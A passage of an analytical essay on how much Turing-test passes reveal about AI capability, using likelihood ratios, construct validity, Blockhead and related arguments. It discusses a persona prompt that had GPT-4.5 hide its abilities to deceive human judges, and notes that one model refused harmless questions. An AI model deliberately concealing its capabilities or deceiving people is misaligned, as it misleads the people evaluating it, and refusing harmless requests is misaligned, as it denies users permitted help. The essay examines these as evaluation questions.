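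Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the judge's task. A trained classifier has seen labelled examples, and a judge comparing two witnesses can't call both human. The Paris chatbots had neither advantage, and they were older than the best judges in Hager and colleagues' study, where accuracy was 40% for GPT-3.5, 48% for GPT-4 and 76% for GPT-5.5. More time to reason made little difference, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% with or without it.

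Newer chatbots are better at telling humans from machines than the Paris result suggests, but most of their improvement is against machines without a persona. When the machine had a persona, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong in 41% of games, even though it could compare both witnesses. Hager and colleagues didn't let their judges ask questions, so we don't yet know how well a current model would do as a live interrogator against GPT-4.5 playing a shy teenager.

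## What a single pass tells us about capability

Whoever the interrogators are, the result of each game is whether or not they took the machine for the human. Anyone assessing the machine's capability has to infer it from that result, and the inference can be wrong, as it can with any single piece of behaviour. A tourist who orders lunch in perfect French may speak the language or may have memorised the sentence from a phrasebook, and the waiter can't tell which from the order alone.

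### Likelihood ratios

Statisticians use the likelihood ratio to measure how well a result separates two explanations, A and B:

likelihood ratio = probability of the result if A is true / probability of the result if B is true

A ratio of 10 means that the result is ten times as probable under A as under B. A ratio of 1 means that the result doesn't help anyone choose between them, and a ratio below 1 favours B. How probable A is in the end also depends on how plausible it was at the start:

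odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose an unknown machine wins a five-minute game, and it is either GPT-4.5 with the persona or ELIZA. In Jones and Bergen's games, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of 254 and ELIZA won 31 of 133, so the likelihood ratio is 0.728/0.233, or about 3.1. If both machines were equally likely to be playing, the win raises the probability that it was GPT-4.5 from 50% to 76%. If ELIZA plays nine games for every one that GPT-4.5 plays, the win raises that probability only from 10% to 26%.

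The ratio falls to 0.93 if GPT-4o replaces GPT-4.5, because GPT-4o won only 27 of its 125 games without a persona. Taken literally, this makes a win very slight evidence that the machine was ELIZA. The counts are too small to show that ELIZA is the better player, but they do show that a win hardly helps distinguish a large language model from a 1960s chatbot.

The next table gives the ratios for a win and a loss in five comparisons, calculated from the published counts. A ratio above 1 favours the machine named first.

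| Comparison | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no persona, against ELIZA | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona, against ELIZA | 1.5 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.5, persona, against ELIZA | 3.1 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.5, persona, against GPT-4.5, no persona | 2.1 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.5, persona, against LLaMa, persona | 1.3 | 0.62 |

A win by the same machine has a ratio of 3.1, 2.1 or 1.3, depending on what else the machine might have been. Anyone who calls a pass "strong evidence" therefore needs to name the rival explanation. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with itself is the hardest to reconcile with reading a pass as evidence of capability, because the trained model is the same and only the prompt differs. A win distinguishes those two prompts (2.1) better than it distinguishes GPT-4.5 without a persona from ELIZA (1.5).

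### What more games can and can't settle

If the games are independent, their ratios multiply. Seven wins in ten games favour GPT-4.5 with the persona over ELIZA by about 130 to 1, and fourteen wins in twenty by about 17,000 to 1. For the full record of 185 wins in 254 games, the ratio has about sixty digits. A modest number of games is therefore enough to rule out a program like ELIZA.

But people who doubt that GPT-4.5 is capable suspect that it is good at seeming human and not much else, and few of them think it works like ELIZA. Nobody has measured the pass rate of a specialist in seeming human, so the following figures are invented. If a generally capable system would win 75% of its games and the specialist 70%, a single win has a ratio of 1.07. After 185 wins in 254 games the ratio is still only 1.2, because the observed 73% lies between the two predictions. If both kinds of system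 would win 73% of the time, the ratio stays at 1 however many games they play.

A very long series of games could separate 75% from 70%, but nobody knows what rate either explanation predicts. The claim that a model is capable doesn't imply any particular pass rate, since GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with one prompt and 36% with another. Someone who thinks each prompt equally likely should expect GPT-4.5 to win 54% of the time, so for them a win favours GPT-4.5 over ELIZA by a factor of only 2.3.

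Reports that state only that a machine passed leave out much of what the games could show. If a machine passes unless it scores significantly below 50%, one that wins 40% of its games in the long run would pass a 76-game test about half the time, while one that wins 73% would almost always pass. A pass is therefore only about twice as likely from the stronger machine, whereas a score of exactly 55 wins in 76 games is more than ten million times as likely. The pass rate also gives a judge's near-guess the same weight as a confident verdict.

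### Winning by seeming ordinary

Unlike most tests, the imitation game does not always reward a candidate for showing more of what it knows. In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) attributes this to Turing's focus on average human intelligence, whereas in everyday speech "intelligent" usually means exceptional. On this reading, the machine must make mistakes because average people do. For example, English speakers are supposed to spell perfectly but never quite manage it, so a program that always spells correctly meets the ideal but differs from nearly everyone. Kabbach calls this "artificial smartness" and thinks it is what language models are for, since their users have little need for a machine that gets things wrong.

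Kabbach concluded that models such as ChatGPT were unlikely to pass, but he allowed that developers could train the same models to make mistakes. The persona prompt had a similar effect, so the 73% pass rate is consistent with his conclusion. The low pass rates without a persona are what we would expect from his account.

Part of Kabbach's argument makes a pass more impressive. The machine has to make the mistakes that ordinary people make, not random ones, and he considers identifying those mistakes a serious scientific challenge. Working them out unaided would take a great deal of knowledge about people, but GPT-4.5 had help from the persona prompt.

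Hiding knowledge also makes individual answers harder to interpret. Suppose an interrogator asks for the capital of Burkina Faso and the witness says it has no idea. A model that is hiding the answer and a model that doesn't know it would give the same reply, so the likelihood ratio for that exchange is 1. Claiming ignorance can help a witness pass this test, whereas leaving an answer blank in an exam loses marks. In Turing's specimen dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry.

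### Could the test have exposed a lack of ability?

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo holds that a result is good evidence for a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that it would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Severity depends on the claim as well as the test, so the same games can be a severe test of one claim and a weak test of another.

Jones and Bergen's games were a fairly severe test of whether a machine can keep up a short, casual chat like a person. ELIZA, which can't do that for long, lost about three games in four. The games were a much weaker test of whether a machine can reason, because interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of them.

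A rough calculation shows how weak a single pass is as evidence of reasoning. A program might chat as convincingly as GPT-4.5 with the persona but be unable to reason. If it lost every game in which the interrogator checked for reasoning, which is 12% of them, it would still win 73% of the rest, or 64% overall. Over 254 games, that is significantly above 50%, so the program would pass even by the stricter standard. This is generous to the program because it assumes that small talk takes no reasoning. A witness in a casual chat has to follow what the interrogator means and stay consistent with what it said earlier, so a pass does rule out the crudest machines, though not one that would fail a school maths test.

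A tester could make the games harder to pass by telling interrogators to set problems. The benefit would be limited, because a witness playing a bored teenager can reply that it is bad at maths. An interrogator who treated such replies as proof of a machine would also mistake many real people for machines.

Jones and Bergen point out that most AI benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, are narrow and fixed, so a model may do well because it has memorised the answers or found a shortcut. An interrogator, by contrast, can ask anything and pursue any weakness that turns up. This freedom is a real strength of the format, but it adds to the evidence of capability only when interrogators use it, and few did.

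### What the pass rate measures

Psychologists faced the same problem long ago with tests of people. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) use the word "construct" for an attribute, such as anxiety, that psychologists assume people have but can observe only indirectly. A test has construct validity if its scores justify conclusions about the construct, not only about how people behave in the test.

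Their worked example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. To decide, the psychologist gathers other facts. High scorers also seem tense to their fraternity brothers, and their thinking suffers more when they receive painful electric shocks. But the scores are almost unrelated to social class or career aims. The first two findings support the anxiety interpretation, and the near absence of a relationship with class or career aims makes it fairly safe to reject ambition.

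A pass rate most plausibly measures either capability or human-likeness. Cronbach and Meehl describe checking what a test measures by comparing groups that ought to differ. For example, the validity of a questionnaire on attitudes to the church would have been seriously in doubt if churchgoers and non-churchgoers had scored the same. GPT-4o is enormously more capable than ELIZA, yet their pass rates were almost the same, and the persona doubled GPT-4.5's pass rate without changing the trained model. Both results are unexpected for a measure of capability but make sense for a measure of human-likeness.

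Jones and Bergen suggest this reading themselves. They write that in 1950 intelligence may have looked like the biggest obstacle to seeming human, which would explain why Turing imagined questions about chess and poetry. Machines have since become good at such tasks, and other differences from people now stand out more. On this view, capability still matters up to a point, since no rule-based program like ELIZA has come close to a 50% pass rate in their games. Beyond that point, more capability needn't raise the pass rate, and may lower it if it is obvious in the model's replies.

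Ordinary benchmarks have validity problems of their own. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The preregistered Turing tests of 2026 used statistics more carefully than most benchmarks, which makes their pass rates more precise but doesn't change what those rates measure.

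Bean and colleagues advise testers to measure only the phenomenon they are interested in. If a benchmark requires answers in a strict format, for instance, they recommend testing separately whether the model can produce that format. In a Turing test, the extra skill is acting like a person. A researcher interested in reasoning could give a model the same problems with and without the persona prompt, to distinguish what it can work out from what it shows while playing a person.

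Another way to settle the matter would be to check whether models with high pass rates also do well on reasoning benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, show why the result might be hard to interpret. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, often agreed no better than benchmarks for different ones, such as reasoning and knowledge. The rankings from one social bias test were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. So even if pass rates rose with reasoning scores, they might reflect some general quality of the models rather than reasoning in particular. For now there is little data to correlate, because Jones and Bergen's five-minute games included only three language models, one of them without the persona.

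### One success, one failure

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies to machines a distinction that cognitive scientists make about people. Competence is what a system has the underlying capacity to do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Some machines approach human accuracy but fail in strange, unhuman ways, and Firestone asks when such failures reveal a deep difference and when they are superficial.

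A failure in a Turing test may well be superficial in this sense. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that incidental demands of a task can mask what a model can do. In the imitation game, the incidental demand is to pass for a person. GPT-4o and ELIZA are almost equally likely to lose (the likelihood ratio is 1.02), so an observer can learn almost nothing from a loss about which of them was playing. ChatGPT-4 failed Restrepo Echavarría's test because it seemed *more* intelligent than the human, so its failure is little evidence that it lacked intelligence.

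A single success, by contrast, can overstate capability, because a system may succeed once at something it can't do dependably. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how large the difference between occasional and dependable success can be in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row.

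The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they met the sixteen-answer standard in only 85.8% of the groups. Small differences between models on single tries became large ones under that standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%) and 29.4 points behind on the sixteen-answer standard (63.0% against 92.4%). If capability means what a system can *reliably* do, the sixteen-answer figures are closer to measuring it, while a single success is closer to what the single-try figures measure.

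A pass rate can't show how reliably a machine imitates a person. Kelly and colleagues' questions have right answers, so a perfectly reliable model would score 100%, but in a three-party test a perfect imitation of a person would win half its games, and it would win four in a row about one time in sixteen. When a machine loses, the tester can't tell whether it made a mistake or the human was unusually convincing.

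Kelly and colleagues' results also show that one failure is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Failing one variant of a question only weakly predicted failing the others, whereas a model that lacked the ability should usually have failed the close variants too. For the twelve best models, in most groups of four variants with any failures, all the failures were on one variant, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six tries.

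Some failures had little to do with ability. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points on the consistency measure because it refused to answer harmless questions. Scores also depend on a model's settings. On mathematical and rule-following questions, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon met the consistency standard in 97.5% of groups when it was allowed a lot of reasoning before answering, and in 55.1% when it was allowed little. As with GPT-4.5 and its two prompts, the same model scored differently under different conditions, so neither score alone is a reliable measure of the model itself.

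### The cumulative case for human-level intelligence

Even if one pass is weak evidence, it might still contribute to a strong case. In *Nature* in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have artificial general intelligence, or AGI. (Leon Bergen is not the Ben Bergen who ran the Turing tests.) They define general intelligence as ability across many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with strong performance in each. They don't require perfection or human-like thinking, and they point out that no person can do everything.

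Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three increasingly demanding levels of evidence in Chen and colleagues' argument. The lowest, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman level consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached the first two levels.

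They defend the method by comparing it with how people judge one another. They argue that people infer a colleague's understanding from her conversation and the problems she solves, without looking inside her head. "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates," they write in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

The arithmetic of likelihood ratios supports this in principle. Ten independent results, each with a ratio of only 2, together give a ratio of about 1,000. But this works only if every result discriminates against the same rival explanation. If the rival is a system that imitates people well without being generally able, a pass has a ratio near 1 and adds almost nothing. Almost all the evidence therefore has to come from the expert tier, and Chen and colleagues could drop the Turing test from their case without weakening it much. They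 do place it on the lowest tier, that of adequate conversation, which is roughly what a pass supports.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object to the whole method, arguing that success on particular tasks is poor evidence of general intelligence because developers can train models for the tests. They cite Eugene Goostman as a program that relied on conversational tricks and gullible judges. Their deeper objection is that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Psychologists once trained pigeons to sort photographs by whether they showed people, and the pigeons could do this with pictures they had never seen, but nobody inferred that they could reason abstractly. In a more recent comparison, language models often reached the same verdicts as people on whether news sources were reliable, but they used different criteria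 and stayed confident where people hesitated.

This argument is persuasive about the Turing test but less so about the expert tier. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down models' mathematical results as isolated solutions to problems that may have stayed open because they were obscure. That description doesn't fit the results of late 2026, which include solutions to some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

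The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, explains why the comparison with judging a colleague fails. He writes that a quick look is normally enough to recognise fruit in a grocery store, but wouldn't be if many people had spent years making things that look like fruit. Similarly, an observer should take into account that engineers built the machine and that it didn't grow up or go to school. Fluent conversation has a high likelihood ratio as evidence of understanding in a person, because hardly any human being could converse fluently without it. The ratio is lower for a machine trained on vast amounts of human text, because that training makes a rival explanation more plausible.

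The results of *Humanity's First Exam* support Maudlin on this point. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and they did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where the models were among their weakest. Across 19 kinds of question, the accuracy of people and models was negatively correlated (−0.64). Somebody who chats easily can almost certainly count the mugs in a photograph, but that expectation comes from experience with people, and it doesn't carry over to machines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the mistake of perceiving a human-like mind in fluent text that isn't sufficient evidence of one. (Pareidolia is the tendency to see faces in clouds.)

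Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, takes the asymmetry further, arguing that we have no explanation for human behaviour other than intelligence, while statistical prediction of the next piece of text is enough to explain a language model's behaviour. On this view, anyone who claims AGI would need to show behaviour that such prediction can't fully explain.

That demand seems too strong. Everything a language model writes comes from predicting text, so no behaviour could meet it. Predicting text is also compatible with being able to do algebra, because a network might predict the next line of a solution *by* doing the algebra. In Johnson's account, Leon Bergen makes the related point that researchers lack a detailed explanation of how these abilities emerged. Knowing the training method does make shallow imitation a serious possibility, as Maudlin says, but it doesn't establish that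 the model is only imitating.

These objections make a pass weaker evidence of capability, but they are not evidence that the models lack it. When a result has a likelihood ratio close to 1, an observer should keep whatever opinion the other evidence supports, and for current models that evidence is extensive.

### A proof that convinces a computer

Mathematics provides a different kind of evidence. Kelly and colleagues list a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis among the recent achievements of AI models. They say the proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians have tried to prove it for well over a century.

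Slang, modesty and a delay before the answer don't affect the checking program's result, so the prover can't gain by seeming human or by hiding what it knows. A system without mathematical ability would have practically no chance of producing such a proof, so a single success makes the likelihood ratio enormous. Nobody needs a baseline, a panel of interrogators or a second witness to interpret that success.

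A proof has some of the same problems as a pass. People may have contributed ideas or chosen the approach, which raises the same question about credit as the persona prompt does. A proof also shows what a system achieved once, perhaps after many failed attempts, and is evidence only of mathematical ability. Kelly and colleagues mention these triumphs to contrast them with the elementary questions that models still get wrong.

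## Whether any conversation test could show intelligence

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine with no intelligence at all could pass a conversation test of any length. On his view, a pass would still be weak evidence of intelligence if the Turing test were made much harder than Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, for instance by giving experts several hours to ask whatever they liked.

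### A machine that looks up its replies

Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not being cleverer than other people. Turing's test depends on human judges, who can be gullible or prejudiced against a machine-like style. As an example of gullibility, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. Block therefore improves the view he wants to attack by dropping the judges and considering a simpler claim, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He grants, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define "sensibly".

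His argument against this claim runs as follows:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, everything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine that only looks up stored replies could have that capacity.
3. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
4. Therefore intelligence is not the same as this capacity, and whether a reply is intelligent depends partly on the process that produced it.

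Block supports the second premise by describing the machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead. English has a finite number of words and a person can type only so many in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party replies sensibly throughout. To make the replies convincing, the team imagines what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. During the test, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the interrogator's first remark, picks one at random and types its second line. After the interrogator's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with the three lines typed so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

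Block writes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who seems brilliant at chess because he plays two grandmasters at once and repeats each one's moves against the other, a method he got from a comic book.

The third premise doesn't apply to machines in general. Block accepts that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people built it. He also thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because their minds worked differently from ours. He objects that looking up replies lacks the "richness" that intelligence needs, though he admits he can't say much about what this richness is. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the lookup machine isn't intelligent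 but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, determines this.

Some philosophers would reject the third premise. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a view, associated with Proudfoot, that a machine thinks if people playing the game react to it as a thinker. Block considers it silly to tie thought so closely to human judgement, because people's reactions depend on how suspicious they are and how much they know about machines.

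### How fast the table grows

Suppose the interrogator can make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, and the machine needs one stored reply for each possible sequence of remarks. It needs 1,000 replies for the first turn and 1,000 × 1,000 for the second. For turn *n* it needs:

1,000ⁿ = 10³ⁿ replies

The next table applies this to conversations of different lengths. The number of turns for the five- and fifteen-minute games is half the median number of messages in Jones and Bergen's studies.

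| Conversation | Interrogator's turns | Replies needed for the last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Typical five-minute game | 4 | 10¹² |
| Typical fifteen-minute game | 11 | 10³³ |
| Block's one-hour test | 50 | 10¹⁵⁰ |

A trillion short replies would fit on a few large hard disks, and the world's population could write them if each person wrote about 120. The fifty-turn table is physically impossible because the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

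A thousand remarks per turn is also far too few. English carries roughly one bit per character, so there are about 2⁴⁰, or a trillion, plausible forty-character remarks. At that rate, even four turns would need about 10⁴⁸ replies. Block estimates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations for an hour.

Block knew this and replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. If someone defines a square as a figure with four equal sides, a rhombus refutes the definition even if nobody has ever drawn one. This is a good answer to a claim about what intelligence *is*, but it is less useful to a tester judging an actual machine. Turing, too, was concerned with machines that somebody could build.

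### A proof that leaves a small chance of error

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block is right in principle but asks what we could conclude if a machine that fits inside the universe passed. He assumes, generously, that the universe can store 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table of replies to everything an interrogator might say would exceed that capacity after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to speak. Even if this estimate of capacity were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit would be only about 800 words.

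A typed five-minute game may well contain fewer than 140 words from the interrogator, but this hardly matters in practice, because real computers can store far less than the universe could. LLaMa-3.1-405B kept up conversations that were typically 22 messages long in the fifteen-minute study. It can't have been looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation, because it consists of 405 billion adjustable numbers, fewer than half the replies that the smallest table above requires.

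A machine might still store replies to the *likely* conversations and fail on the rest. To deal with this, Shieber borrows the idea of an interactive proof from theoretical computer science. Suppose somebody claims that two enormous networks of dots and lines have different structures, and you have no practical way of checking. You secretly choose one network at random, shuffle its dots and ask which one you shuffled. The other person can work out the answer if the structures differ, but has to guess if they are the same, because the shuffled network could have come from either. Someone guessing will get twenty answers right in a row about once in a million attempts. This isn't a proof in the ordinary sense, but you can make the chance of error as small as you like by repeating the test.

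In the Turing test, the interrogator would draw sequences of remarks at random from all the possible ones and judge whether the machine's replies were sensible. Shieber says that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it can reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences. If a machine lacks that capacity, its chance of nevertheless replying sensibly to more than three quarters of *k* random sequences is less than:

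e^(−k/16)

For 100 sequences that is about 1 in 500, and for 300 about 1 in 140 million. (Shieber gives 1 in ten billion for 300, which doesn't match his formula.)

GPT-4.5's 73% pass rate and Shieber's three quarters measure different things, although the numbers are close. Shieber's figure is the share of conversations that are sensible, and he supposes that people would manage 99%. A pass rate is the share of tests won against another witness, so a perfect imitation of a person would average 50%.

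Jones and Bergen's games also fall far short of random sampling. Interrogators seldom tested knowledge or reasoning, so the results are mostly evidence about small talk. Shieber points out that a transcript is no proof to its readers, who can't tell whether the interrogator kept to subjects the machine was known to handle well. Only an interrogator who chose the questions freely can rule that out, so people who read about a pass in the news can't.

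### Systems that are not tables

Shieber claims to have answered Block, but not to have shown that passing is enough for intelligence. His conclusion also needs the premise that anything that can reply sensibly to almost any remark without an enormous memory is intelligent. For language models, that premise is what is in dispute. A model composes replies to remarks nobody has made before, but it might do so by something like reasoning or by combining many shallow patterns, and neither method needs Block's table.

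Block also foresaw a simpler program. Real people misread questions, get bored and complain about the test, so a program that only had to do as well as they do might manage with a fairly small set of stored conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's. Random questions from all areas of human knowledge would probably expose it, but questions about its weekend might not, especially if it was posing as a shy teenager.

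Block also imagined a robot that predicts what you would say by applying a complete scientific theory of your psychology, and suggested that it arguably wouldn't be thinking. This is much harder to accept than his claim about the table, because the robot would have to represent your reasoning to predict the result. Shieber reports that Block later told him the claim about the robot went too far.

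The surviving part of Block's argument is that the process behind a system's answers matters. Studying a model's internal workings can therefore reveal something about whether it reasons or matches patterns that a longer conversation might not.

### Induction and quick probes

In a 1976 paper that Shieber discusses, the philosopher James Moor called the test "a source of good inductive evidence" that a machine thinks, rather than requiring it to provide proof. Douglas Stalker objected that a pass is better explained by the machine following a program. Moor answered that thinking explains it at least as well. He seems right that the program alone doesn't settle whether the machine thinks, because a machine might think *by* following a program, just as people think by means of their brain cells.

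Moor's approach suits likelihood ratios and allows later evidence to overturn the conclusion. But a sample supports conclusions only about things like those in the sample. Hundreds of successful five-minute chats are strong evidence that the machine can manage another one, but much weaker evidence about whether it could follow a long argument.

Daniel Dennett thought a good interrogator could get around this with very few questions. In a 1985 essay quoted by Shieber, he called Turing's test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" because answering an unrestricted question can draw on a vast range of abilities. To explain why a joke is funny, for example, a witness may have to understand the words, the situation and what each character wrongly believes.

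In *Turing Tests* (1986), the computer scientist Oscar Firschein told an AI mailing list about Dennett's essay and its comparison with judging cities. Dennett proposed calling a city great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor could hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. These things matter little in themselves, but a place that has them all normally has much else. The test would stop working if a small town hired some musicians, athletes and a cook and rented a cheap Rembrandt to pass.

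The five-minute games were weak evidence of intelligence, partly because few interrogators asked probing questions and the researchers had prepared the witness specifically for this test. Even with better interrogators, a few questions can test for many abilities only if those abilities usually occur together. They do in people, but the models in *Humanity's First Exam* were excellent at logical deduction and poor at some tasks people find trivial. A tester who wants to know whether a machine has a particular ability should test it directly.

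### Questions that only a human could answer

The cognitive scientist Robert French thought Turing's test was too hard, and for the wrong reason. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he argued that a computer could pass a rigorous version only if it had experienced the world as people have. The interrogator could expose any other computer with "subcognitive" questions, which probe unconscious associations built up over a lifetime.

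French's examples include rating "Flugblogs" from 0 to 10 as a name for a computer company, and then for air-filled bags worn on the feet to cross a swamp. Another asks whether holding Coca-Cola in your mouth feels more like pins and needles in your foot or cold water on your head. These questions have no correct answers, but people's answers follow a pattern. The interrogator puts a long list of them to a sample of the population before the test, and then picks as the human the witness whose answers are closer to the average. A machine might guess well once or twice, but French doubted it could reproduce the whole pattern.

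French was writing before large language models, which have never tasted Coca-Cola but have learned from a vast amount of text by people who have. Experiments can test how much of the pattern they pick up from text. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) included word association among its six tasks, which is close to what French had in mind. Its title, which covers language and vision together, suggests that the advantage French thought humans had is at least shrinking.

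A five-minute game is too short for his method, because a long list of ratings won't fit in four messages. In a longer game the method might catch many machines, but it would catch them for not being human, so an intelligent Martian would fail too. Adding rating questions would therefore make a pass more impressive as imitation but not much better as evidence of intelligence.

### The case against aiming at a pass

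Hayes and Ford object to passing the test as a goal for AI research. To win, a machine must not only converse well but also keep track of the impression it makes, hide any inhuman talents, and persuade the judge that the other player is the machine. They conclude that researchers would be building "an artificial con artist". One program that won the Loebner Prize sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. Some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-constructed paragraphs.

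Some critics compare the goal of making machines seem human with early attempts at flight. Inventors copied birds for centuries because birds were their only example, and progress came when they stopped. On this view, making a capable machine pass for human is like gluing a beak and feathers onto an airplane. The persona prompt behind GPT-4.5's 73% pass rate fits this description well, since it had the model hide much of what it could do.

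Events since 1995 mostly support Hayes and Ford. Developers made language models useful without making them seem human by default, and Jones and Bergen had to add the human manner afterwards. French came to a similar view in *Moving beyond the Turing Test* (2012), where he argued that computers should interact with people rather than imitate them.

Passing a conversation test can be useful evidence of intelligence, even though it is a poor goal. We would learn more if the machine passed without anyone having prepared it for the test than if its designers had spent years making it imitate human typing errors.

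### The Kurzweil and Kapor wager

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass a much more demanding test by the end of 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stake at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews. That is one trial, and a session has at least three. The computer has to meet two conditions:

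- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- Its median rank for humanness equals or exceeds that of at least two of the three people.

A three-member committee chooses the judges and the human witnesses. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third. Kapor's side can therefore press for difficult judges. All the witnesses may adopt a persona with an invented life history.

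At the pace of the fifteen-minute games, a two-hour interview would have about 88 turns, and the table of stored replies would need 10²⁶⁴ entries. Judges would also have time for Dennett's probing questions and several hundred of French's ratings. They could teach a witness the rules of an invented game, play it, and come back to it an hour later. But the test's rules don't require any particular questions, so judges might not do any of this.

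In Moor's view, the wager's weakness is that it produces few verdicts. A three-trial session includes 18 hours of conversation with the computer but only nine verdicts on it. GPT-4.5 with the persona played 254 games in about the same total time, estimated from the median game length and with each interrogator's time split between two witnesses.

With only nine verdicts, luck can strongly affect the result. If each judge independently has a 30% chance of calling a certain computer human, it would meet the first condition in about 22% of trials. It would have about a 52% chance of meeting that condition in at least one of the three trials and about a 1% chance of meeting it in all three, and the published rules don't say how many trials it has to pass. Even a perfect imitation of a person could fail the second condition by chance in up to half of all trials, because it has to do at least as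 well as two of the three people.

The bet appears to be still open in late 2026, with no report of a session under its rules. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported in June that two models had passed, but the games behind such reports lasted minutes and followed a different procedure. Kurzweil had expected such reports. After Eugene Goostman's supposed pass in 2014, he posted a transcript to show how poor the program was, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and he predicted a long period of dubious claims. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus think he will probably win, and they put the chance at 85% on the question page *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020).

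### What would make a pass stronger evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that cunning but unintelligent programs might fool almost everyone for five minutes. An hour or two would let the interrogator set multi-step problems, check for contradictions and see whether the witness can learn something new. But extra time helps only if interrogators use it, and in the fifteen-minute study, those who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

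A pass would be stronger evidence of intelligence if the test covered a wider range of questions. Shieber's argument depends on questions drawn at random from everything a person might ask, and a tester could approximate this with a large pool of tasks that the developers hadn't seen. Witnesses would also have to attempt the tasks, because otherwise a machine could avoid most of them with excuses such as being bad at maths.

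Expert interrogators would help if they knew where current models tend to fail and chose questions accordingly. But an expert who recognises a model by its punctuation learns nothing about its intelligence. Testers could therefore ask interrogators to judge separately whether the witness is human and whether it answered sensibly. Block considered a similar change, in which judges rate intelligence directly, and objected that it makes the definition of intelligence circular. That is a problem for a definition, but not for gathering evidence, since examiners in an oral exam judge understanding without first defining it.

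Longer interviews leave time for fewer of them. The 72 hours of interviewing in one session of the wager would fit 72 one-hour three-party games. That would produce eight times as many verdicts on the machine, but allow only about half an hour with each witness.

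## What a pass tells us about persuasiveness

A pass is better evidence of persuasiveness in the narrow sense than of intelligence, because every game is an attempt to make somebody believe that a machine is human. Jones and Bergen call the test "a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive people". To infer intelligence from a pass, one also has to argue that only an intelligent machine could have kept up the conversation.

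The games directly measure something quite limited. After a few minutes, GPT-4.5 with the persona got most of the students and Prolific workers who questioned it to name it as the human. Participants lost nothing by being wrong, and they didn't have to act on their verdicts by sending money or giving away a password.

### What else could explain a win

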